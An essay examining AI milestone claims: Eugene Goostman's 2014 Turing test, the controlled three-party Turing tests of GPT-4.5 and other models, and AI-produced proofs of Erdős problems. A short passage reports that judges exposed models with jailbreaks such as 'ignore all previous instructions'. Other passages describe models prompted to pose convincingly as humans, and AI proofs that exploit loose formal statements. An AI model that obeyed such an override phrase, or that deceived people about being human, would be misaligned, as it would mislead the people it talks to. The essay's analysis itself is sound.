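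The winning program, Eugene Goostman, simulates a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who has a guinea pig and speaks English as a second language. Its developers began work in 2001. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said Eugene's age makes it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". At a similar event in 2012, the program fooled judges 29% of the time, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy "Eugene Goostman" Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012). In 2014 the organisers credited it with fooling ten of thirty judges, or 33%. Elbot came second with 27%.

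The University of Reading's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), announced that a computer had passed the test "for the very first time". It gave the pass mark as fooling more than 30% of judges, a figure that comes from Turing's forecast. Phys.org republished the release as *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), in a version that called Eugene a "supercomputer". The university later corrected this to "computer programme", but New Electronics had already used "supercomputer" in its headline. Computer Weekly repeated the claim of a "historic milestone". Other outlets were more careful, and Gonzalez and Dvorsky of io9 put "passed" in quotation marks.

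Critics quickly disputed the result. Shieber argued in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that a real pass requires judges to do no better than chance, but these judges had identified Eugene as a machine almost 70% of the time. He thought Eugene used the same tricks as ELIZA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a chat in which he asked Eugene how many legs a camel has. Eugene answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and gave the same answer for an ant. It also did not say whether a shoebox is bigger than Mount Everest when he asked.

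Techdirt pointed out that another program, Cleverbot, had supposedly passed three years earlier by convincing 59% of judges. At the Royal Society, Cleverbot convinced 7% of judges. The program may have changed in between, but such a large gap suggests the percentage depends heavily on how the organisers run the test.

### Counting the ten judges

In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) published the ten conversations behind the 33%. According to the press release, Eugene had convinced all ten judges that it was human, but the paper shows that only six marked it as human. The other four marked it "unsure", which the organisers counted as a failure to identify the machine.

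The judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, yet the score sheet let them mark both as human, and four of the six did. Only two judges got the pair the wrong way round, taking Eugene for the human and the human for a machine. The result therefore depends on the counting rule:

| What counts as fooling a judge | Judges out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Eugene human and the real human a machine | 2 | 7% |
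| Marked Eugene human | 6 | 20% |
| Marked Eugene human or "unsure" (the organisers' rule) | 10 | 33% |
| Misjudged, or was unsure about, either witness | 13 | 43% |

Two other reasonable rules put Eugene below Warwick and Shah's own pass mark, though they describe the rule they chose as strict because they could have claimed the 43%. Even under their rule, fooling nine of the thirty judges would have been exactly 30% and not enough, so the milestone depended on a single judge. If Eugene hadn't improved since 2012 and still had a 29% chance of fooling each judge, it would have fooled ten or more of the thirty by luck about 36% of the time.

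Other choices also made the test easier. Judges had only five minutes to type to two witnesses at once, and in the ten published conversations they sent Eugene between four and nine messages each. In all ten, Eugene asked where the judge came from. Questions like this used up time, because a judge who answered used a turn without testing anything.

The organisers wanted ordinary judges, in line with Turing's remark that the jury "should not be expert about machines". But ordinary judges tend to make small talk, and several talked about the weather. Even a judge who knew about robotics began by asking Eugene its height and weight. None of the ten judges asked Eugene anything like Aaronson's question about the camel. One did ask a witness how many left hands she had, but that witness was the human, and the judge then marked her as a machine. Bennie Mols, a science writer who also judged that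 day, describes in Communications of the ACM how he caught one chatbot by asking for personal opinions and a view on the situation in Ukraine.

The hidden humans didn't help the judges much either. One teenager, asked by a judge whether he was a computer, replied, "What do you think?" In Turing's game the human witness tries to help the interrogator, but here the organisers only asked people to be themselves and offered no reward for being convincing.

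Critics emphasized the persona, which did excuse Eugene's odd grammar and gaps in knowledge. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Eugene revealed little of it in most of these conversations. Of the six judges who marked Eugene as human, one took it for an adult native speaker of English and another for a teenage girl, although Computer Weekly reported that a third of the judges believed they were talking to a 13-year-old boy.

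Two features of the event did make it harder for the programs. The judges could raise any topic, unlike in the early Loebner contests, and they compared each machine with a human. Warwick and Shah had already found that machines do worse with a human alongside.

### What a contest can establish

The Royal Society event showed that a scripted program could leave ten of thirty mostly non-expert judges either fooled or unsure after five minutes. This is a finding about how people chat with strangers, and Warwick was right that it matters for online fraud. It is very weak evidence of general intelligence, because a program that can't say how many legs a camel has is clearly a narrow system. Since such a program has passed, a later pass under the same rules would also be weak evidence of general intelligence.

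The organisers had an outside adjudicator, John Barnden of the University of Birmingham. An adjudicator can check that the organisers applied their rules correctly, but that doesn't settle whether 30% was a sensible pass mark or whether "unsure" should count as a success. The organisers made those decisions, and the university that ran the event also announced the result. Most newspaper readers had no way of knowing that the program would have failed under other choices.

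By contrast, the Loebner committee had opposed a similar claim after its 1991 contest, when Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the committee, threatened to sue on its behalf, and Weintraub apparently withdrew the claim. His program had fooled half its judges, a larger share than Eugene did.

Organisers could make such claims easier to trust by publishing the scoring rules before the contest and every transcript straight afterwards. It would also help if people who want opposite results agreed on the rules. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did this in 2002, when they negotiated the terms of a $20,000 charity bet on the Turing test. When the news about Eugene came out, people congratulated Kurzweil on winning, but he tried the program and called the announcement premature.

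## Controlled Turing tests of language models

Eugene Goostman's pass depended on a scoring rule chosen by the people who announced it. Experimental psychologists guard against this by preregistering their studies, or filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. They can also assign participants at random and include a weak program as a baseline to check that the judges can spot a machine at all. Since 2024, some researchers have tested language models this way.

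### Two-party tests in 2023 and 2024

The largest test was an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played in the first month. They mistook the bot for a person in 40% of chats with bots, and the person for a bot in 27% of chats with people.

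The game was not a controlled experiment. Anyone could play as often as they liked, each side usually sent only four or five messages, and some people pretended to be bots for fun, which lowered the human score. The bots played characters, such as a sassy production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran a public online Turing test of OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they report that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games when it used its best prompt. The figure was 22% for ELIZA and 66% for humans.

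Jones and Bergen then ran a preregistered version with five-minute chats, recruiting 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real humans 67% (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024).

Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which Jones and Bergen counted as a pass because it did not differ significantly from 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But judges accepted real people as human significantly more often. A two-party score also depends on how suspicious the judges are, since a judge can call every witness a machine. They suspect that people's growing respect for AI explains why a third of the humans failed to convince their judges.

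### The three-party experiments

A three-party test removes that problem, because the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and has to pick which. Jones and Bergen posted the results of two such experiments in March 2025. A journal published them in May 2026, with a third experiment, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

The participants in the first experiment were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit. The second experiment repeated the first with 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human and gave a reason. The two experiments produced 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

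The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served as baselines.

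The win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
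| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. Choosing the best of many attempts can inflate a result, because the best attempt is often partly lucky. They avoided this by testing their choices again on new participants. But the 73% is still the score of a carefully chosen combination of model and prompt, and other combinations may do much worse.

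### Why 73% and 56% mean different things

Judges who can't tell the human from the machine will pick the machine about half the time. Over 250 games, guessing would usually produce a win rate between 44% and 56%. GPT-4.5's 73% is far outside that range, so chance is not a plausible explanation. LLaMa's 56% is at the edge of the range and is an average of two groups. Prolific workers chose LLaMa over the human significantly more than half the time, while undergraduates chose it 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

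Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Under this rule, a model can pass because the experiment was too small to detect a real difference. Among the undergraduates, LLaMa won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%. If the true rate were 36%, the judges would be identifying the human nearly two-thirds of the time. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won only 32 of 76 games against Prolific workers, which was also not significantly below chance.

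The experiment included ELIZA to address this objection. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were paying enough attention to catch a poor imitator and weren't all guessing, but not that the experiment could have detected a slightly imperfect one.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which means they could tell it apart from people but misidentified which was which. Reversing every verdict would make them right 73% of the time. So if passing means being indistinguishable from a human, LLaMa came closer than GPT-4.5 did.

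Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) discuss the earlier two-party result in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. They argue that a machine should never score above 50%, and that if one does, the experimenters made a mistake. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win most rounds because of their personality or the way they write. A machine could be better than most people at seeming human, just as it could be better at writing poems.

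That is a good defence of the experiment, but it changes what the result means. The test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, and Jones and Bergen accept that this isn't a direct measure of humanlikeness. They also say that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect among people who only read transcripts of Turing tests.

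### How much the persona prompt contributes

With the minimal prompt, which left out the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. With this prompt, GPT-4.5 was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, so a win rate is a poor measure of knowledge or reasoning ability.

The persona prompt also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-4o never received it in these experiments, so its 21% is weak evidence that OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party test in which judges took GPT-4o for human 77% of the time when it had a persona. UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, wrongly states that each language model received a persona prompt.

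A critic could say that the researchers who wrote the persona prompt, not the model, passed the test. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, whose replies all come from rules a person wrote. A model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to adopt the persona without a prompt.

This answer works well for claims about deception, because a scammer can write a prompt too. It works less well for claims about intelligence, because working out how to seem human is part of the task Turing set the machine, and here the researchers did some of it. Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily infer which behaviour would seem human.

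The persona also helps the model in the way that paranoia helped PARRY, since nobody expects long or careful answers from a shy teenager. Jones and Bergen partly accept this, but they argue that superficial tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. That doesn't follow if the judges rely on superficial signs. A model prompted to use slang can beat a person who writes in full sentences. The model still has to hold a sensible conversation, which ELIZA can't do, but if it can, style may decide whether the judge picks it over the person.

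### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing used in his own examples. Judges most often explained their decisions by citing writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many just had a gut feeling.

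The most successful judges typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either method. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that language models learn from vast amounts of writing about experiences such as love and the feel of wind on one's face, so they have plenty to imitate.

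None of this proves that a particular question works, because skilful judges may prefer certain questions. Undergraduates asked about logic and maths more often than Prolific workers did, but they were more accurate with all but one of the other strategies too. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human witness, since they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

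Questions that help judges tell humans from models may also stop working. In Jones and Bergen's two-party test of GPT-4, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, well above average. The two experiments used different formats, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with newer models having become better at describing experiences they never had.

Some judges mistook ELIZA for the human because it didn't behave like the AI they knew, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". The witness not knowing something was also one of the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict. Both findings suggest that by 2025 judges expected a machine to be polite and well informed, so a model had to hide some of its knowledge to win. Hayes and Ford had complained about this requirement thirty years earlier.

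GPT-4o scored no higher than ELIZA, so the test can't be ranking machines by intelligence. The results are much better evidence that language models can pose as human strangers in a short chat. Jones and Bergen mostly read them this way, although some commentators have since used them to argue that AGI already exists.

### Longer chats and better-motivated judges

In their third experiment, Jones and Bergen raised the time limit from five minutes, the length in Turing's forecast, to fifteen and did not let judges finish early. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona.

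GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was marginally significant. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause their earlier results.

That is fair about passing, but extra time may have helped the judges a little. In the five-minute games on Prolific, which are the right comparison, LLaMa won 65% and ELIZA 27%. Both won about ten percentage points less often in the longer games. Each drop is small enough to be chance, and the judges were different people, so the experiment doesn't show what effect an hour of questioning would have.

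Rahimov and colleagues think the judges' motivation matters as well as time. They object that Jones and Bergen offered no bonus for correct verdicts and didn't check that participants had understood the instructions. Participants also switched between judging and being judged, which might have confused them. Rahimov and colleagues take the judges' failure to spot ELIZA about a quarter of the time as a sign that something was wrong with the set-up.

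They ran their own experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site that pays people for small tasks. In the simple version, a judge talked to one witness for two minutes. In the enhanced version, the judge passed a short quiz, then talked to a human and a machine side by side for five minutes. Both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge was right. When the machine had a persona, 18 of 41 judges (44%) were right in the simple version and 22 of 31 (71%) in the enhanced one. Without a persona, the figures were 68% and 93%.

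The improvement is large, but Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the format, the quiz and the payment at once, so the experiment can't show which changes mattered. The single witness in the simple version was also always a machine, so a judge who answered "machine" every time would have scored 100%. The machine was Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly one four-hundredth of the parameters (adjustable numbers) of the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. The experiment supports the claim that careful conditions help judges identify a weak model, but it doesn't show whether they would have identified GPT-4.5.

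In two other three-party tests, judges also usually identified the machine. Rahimov and colleagues report that judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time in a study by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, which had no time limit. In a study by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations of about seven minutes. Both tests used older models than GPT-4.5, and the researchers ran them differently, so the difference in results could come from the models, the prompts or the conditions. The results do show that language models don't pass automatically.

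### An independent test in Finland

The best independent check so far is a Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), which reports a three-party test conducted in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They preregistered that prediction.

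Segersven and Henttonen also addressed the complaint about personas written by researchers. They described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It produced a persona much like the ones researchers had written: a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The experiment used this prompt with one added instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's.

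Of the 36 judges, 17 (47%) correctly identified the human, 16 (44%) chose the machine, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The model therefore passed under the preregistered rule. This weakens the objection that a model needs a human to tell it how to seem human, although a person still had to ask the model to write the prompt.

With so few judges, the result is imprecise enough that a true accuracy of about two-thirds would still fit the data. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to show that their judges could catch one, and they acknowledge that matching the length of the human's answers may have helped the model. The test had no time limit and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average and were also answering another judge's questions during the same session.

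The study is most informative about why judges went wrong. After every question, they chose the witness they thought was human and explained why. Half of them began by relying on language, which led to more wrong verdicts than right ones. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases and were right in only 2. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen, but the judge ignored the content of both answers and picked the other witness because its answer lacked a comma and used a spoken form of a verb.

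Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a self, such as memories and tastes, or tested the known limits of language models. So the model's success depended partly on judges' outdated belief that AI can't write casual Finnish. If judges learn that it can, the same model might do worse.

### The missing expert judges

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled three-party test with specialists in AI or psychology as the judges. Jones and Bergen note this gap, and also suggest paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback. They found that participants who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no better at identifying the models. But these were ordinary participants, and few of them are likely to have practised exposing a model.

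Experts in a subject may have a different kind of advantage. Segersven and Arminen's *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025) tested a language model against rock climbers. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model got the facts and the slang right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training weren't convincing. It is unknown whether newer models have the same weakness. A pass would be much stronger evidence if experts questioned the model at length, but researchers have tried this version of the test least.

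## Single announcements of solved Erdős problems

Jones and Bergen fixed their scoring rule in advance and reported every game. People who announce that AI has solved an Erdős problem rarely do anything similar. They post a proof online, often after trying the model on many other problems, and others then judge its value.

These announcements resemble case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes a single patient. A case report can show that something happened at least once, but not how often, because doctors don't write up everyone who took the same drug and stayed ill. Even a single reported success needs checking. Since October 2025, checkers have found that mathematicians had solved some of the announced problems decades earlier, and that for others the AI had answered an easier question than the intended one. A few solutions held up, though some were much more impressive than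 others.

### Old solutions announced as new

The best-known false alarm dates from October 2025. Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had all been open for decades. Sellke's post was accurate, but Weil turned its description of a website's listings into a claim that no one had solved the problems before.

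Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the researchers admitted their mistake and that most of the posts disappeared. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Some of the criticism was too pessimistic. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was getting "fuzzier", and complained that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet. But Sellke had claimed only that the problems were listed as open, and finding ten solutions that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-5 could search mathematical literature, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 could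 prove something new, so it supports neither Olson's pessimism nor Weil's excitement.

The next false alarm involved an actual proof. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were friends from an online chat server about AI. In December 2025 they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem sound easier than it was.

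Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had fully resolved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In an apology quoted by Quanta Magazine, Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

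It is hard to say what #333 shows about GPT-5.2, because an outsider can't easily tell how the model produced the proof. If it worked out the proof independently, that is evidence of mathematical ability, even though Erdős solved the problem first. If it reproduced the 1977 argument, or a later version of it, from its training data, it was closer to Block's chess player copying moves between two boards. The case does show that the "open" label was weak evidence that a problem was unsolved, since the site collects Erdős's problems and had missed a solution by Erdős himself.

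### Proofs of an easier statement

A proof can be new and correct and still not answer the question Erdős asked. Problem 124, for example, has an easy version that can be proved in only a few lines.

Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding up powers of a given set of bases, using each power at most once. He asked this about any set of different bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. For instance, 15 = 7 + 4 + 3 + 1.

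At the end of November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal statement of this problem to Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle proved that the answer is yes. The mathematics needed is simple:

- Arrange all the powers in order of size and add them to a stock one at a time. Suppose the stock so far has a total of *T* and can make every number from 1 to *T*. If the next power, *x*, is no bigger than *T* + 1, then adding it lets the stock make every number up to *T* + *x*, with no gaps.
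- For each base *d*, let *dᵐ* be the first power that is at least *x*. The smaller powers of *d* are already in the stock, and they add up to (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
- Adding this up over all the bases shows that *T* is at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is never bigger than *T* + 1, and no gap ever appears.

This would make a good exercise for a mathematics competition. The argument works only because the available powers include 1, the zeroth power of every base. In a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, Erdős posed a harder version in which the powers start higher. Without the 1s, the totals fall slightly short and the argument fails. The bases also can't share a common factor, since if they were all multiples of 3, every sum would be too. Elsewhere Erdős left it unclear whether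 the 1s counted, so Aristotle's version was a fair reading of some of what he wrote, but its proof did not resolve the harder one.

Problem 1077 was a similar case, in which an AI solution answered an easier form of the question than the intended one.

Lean does not protect against this, and a small error in the formal statement can make a famous problem trivial. Suppose someone wrote the Erdős–Straus conjecture in Lean using only whole numbers. Lean rounds division of whole numbers down, so 4/5 becomes 0, as do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. For every *n* above 4, the values 2, 3 and 4 for *x*, *y* and *z* would then satisfy 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*, because both sides would be 0. For *n* = 3 and *n* = 4, the left side rounds to 1, and the values 1, 2 and 3 work. Lean would accept this as a complete proof with every step valid, but the actual conjecture would still be open.

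The fault may lie in Erdős's wording, in Bloom's reading of it, or in the translation into Lean. AI systems are quite likely to find such faults, because exploiting one is often the easiest way to prove the statement as written. Finding one helps whoever maintains the list, but it shouldn't count as solving the problem.

### Problem 728

Ten days after the mistake over #333, Barreto and Price had another candidate, Problem 728. It asks how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. For example, if *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6, then *a* + *b* − *n* is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440.

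The question is trivial without further conditions. If *a* = *n*, the two products are identical, so one always divides the other and the excess can be arbitrarily large. The wording on Bloom's site was vague about which solutions Erdős meant to exclude.

Sothanaphan (2026) gives a dated history of the solution in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. People on the forum agreed that it settled one reading of the problem, but not the one Erdős probably had in mind, and classed it as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the likely intended version. The response was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

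The theorem says that *a* + *b* − *n* can exceed any fixed multiple of log *n* for infinitely many choices of the three numbers, even when *a* and *b* both stay well below *n*. (Here "log" is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly.)

The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, where *k* is the excess. It remains to show that the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *m* + *k* divides the number of ways of choosing *m* things from 2*m*. This can be checked one prime *p* at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times *p* divides the second number equals the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, adding 3 to itself in binary produces two carries, and the number of ways of choosing 3 things from 6 is 20, which is divisible by 2 twice.

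So the proof needs an *m* that produces plenty of carries for every relevant prime. This *m* must also avoid the rare case where one of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k* is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. A typical *m* has many large digits in any base, and large digits force carries. The proof counts the values of *m* between *M* and 2*M* that fail for some prime. When *M* is big enough, there are fewer failures than candidates, so at least one *m* must succeed.

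People on the forum then asked whether the AI had done this alone. Some had thought that the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation, but Barreto said it hadn't, and Terence Tao vouched for the result. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one to this problem and found none. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on the first attempt. That is a reasonable description, though people did choose the problem, notice that the first proof answered a doubtful version of it, work out a better version and ask the AI to solve that.

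The AI proof used an existing method. In 2015, the number theorist Carl Pomerance had shown that for any fixed *k*, *n* + *k* divides the same kind of binomial coefficient for almost every *n*. He used Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave as if random. The AI proof allowed *k* to grow with *n* and handled a more complicated divisor. When people on the forum asked Pomerance about it, he replied on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his argument, and his version used one of the same lemmas. He then wrote a note with slightly stronger bounds than those Sothanaphan had first extracted from the AI proof.

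So a human expert could extend the old method quickly once somebody drew his attention to the question. Tao attributes the lack of earlier work to Erdős having misstated the problem, and to the forum having reconstructed a sensible version only in the previous few months. Mathematicians had therefore had little time to work on the intended question.

AI systems also solved Problem 729 on 10 January and Problem 401 on 11 January, and people soon noticed that modified versions of the argument for Problem 728 solve both. The three count as separate solved problems, but mathematically they are close to a single success.

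Tao thought #728 showed a real increase in what the tools could do, in line with other cases where AI had applied existing methods. That seems right. The result was routine research, but after #333 it mattered that nobody could find it in the literature.

Claims about what AI hasn't done need a date as much as claims about what it has done. A sceptical blog post of 5 January 2026 stated that no AI had yet solved a genuinely open Erdős problem on its own. This was defensible that day, since the forum still classed #728 as a partial result, but it was out of date a day later.

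### Problem 1196

Problem 1196 is a better test because experts had worked on it and got stuck. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as the primes or the numbers from 51 to 100. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. The number 2 adds about 0.72 to the score, while 1,000 adds only about 0.00014.

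The set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.637. Erdős had conjectured this, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved it in 2022. Problem 1196 concerns sets in which every number is large. In the 1960s, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the maximum score for such sets drops towards 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Lichtman had shown that it drops to at most about 1.399. Some sets of arbitrarily large numbers score very close to 1, so the limit cannot be below 1.

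Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on Monday 13 April 2026. He supplied only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper. Lichtman told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it.

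The tidied version of the argument uses a random chain of numbers that starts at 1, with each number dividing the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, because if it contained two, one would divide the other. So the chances of the chain passing through each member of the set add up to at most 1. The argument uses a chain whose chance of passing through a large number *n* is almost exactly 1/(*n* log *n*), which is what *n* contributes to the score. The score of a set of large numbers therefore can't exceed 1 by more than a small error, which shrinks to zero as the numbers grow.

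The right chain is easier to describe going downwards. It moves from *n* to *n*/*q*, where *q* is a divisor of *n* and a power of some prime *p*, with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, it goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. Number theorists call the weights log *p* the von Mangoldt function and have used them for more than a century, but apparently nobody had used them this way on primitive sets.

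Experts had taken a different approach since Erdős's 1935 paper, mostly tracking a number's size and its largest prime factor. This amounts to using a chain that always divides by the largest prime, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Lichtman got further by also tracking the second-largest prime factor, and he had long thought of continuing to the third, fourth and so on. But each extra factor added a dimension to an integral he would have to optimise, which made the calculation very complicated.

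Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, point out that if a set only has to satisfy the weaker condition involving largest prime factors, its score can be about 1.78 times the conjectured limit. The older approach therefore could not have proved the conjecture using this condition alone. Tao told Scientific American that the people who looked at the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than expected.

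Tao wondered at first whether the model had been lucky. In the forum thread under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he warned about "survivor bias". He wrote that people were running models on Erdős problems thousands of times and posting little except the successes, so the model might have tried ideas haphazardly until one worked. He suggested running it again on the same problem without internet access, and asked anyone who did so to announce the experiment beforehand and report the results whatever they were.

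Arb Research, a research consultancy, shared ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, which it had instructed not to search the internet. From a quick reading, Tao reported that eight runs produced claimed proofs and the other two only rated the conjecture as plausible. The eight took 38 to 67 minutes. None of them highlighted the von Mangoldt chain, but almost all built some random chain for the same purpose. Tao concluded that the problem had several natural routes to a solution and was quite tractable by any of them.

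This is strong evidence against luck. The model was the same one Price had used, so it couldn't have learned the April proof in training. However, it was only asked not to search the internet, which is a weaker safeguard than cutting off access. Tao was also counting claimed proofs and had not checked each in detail. Eight out of ten isn't a success rate for Erdős problems in general, because Arb chose a problem the model was already known to have solved.

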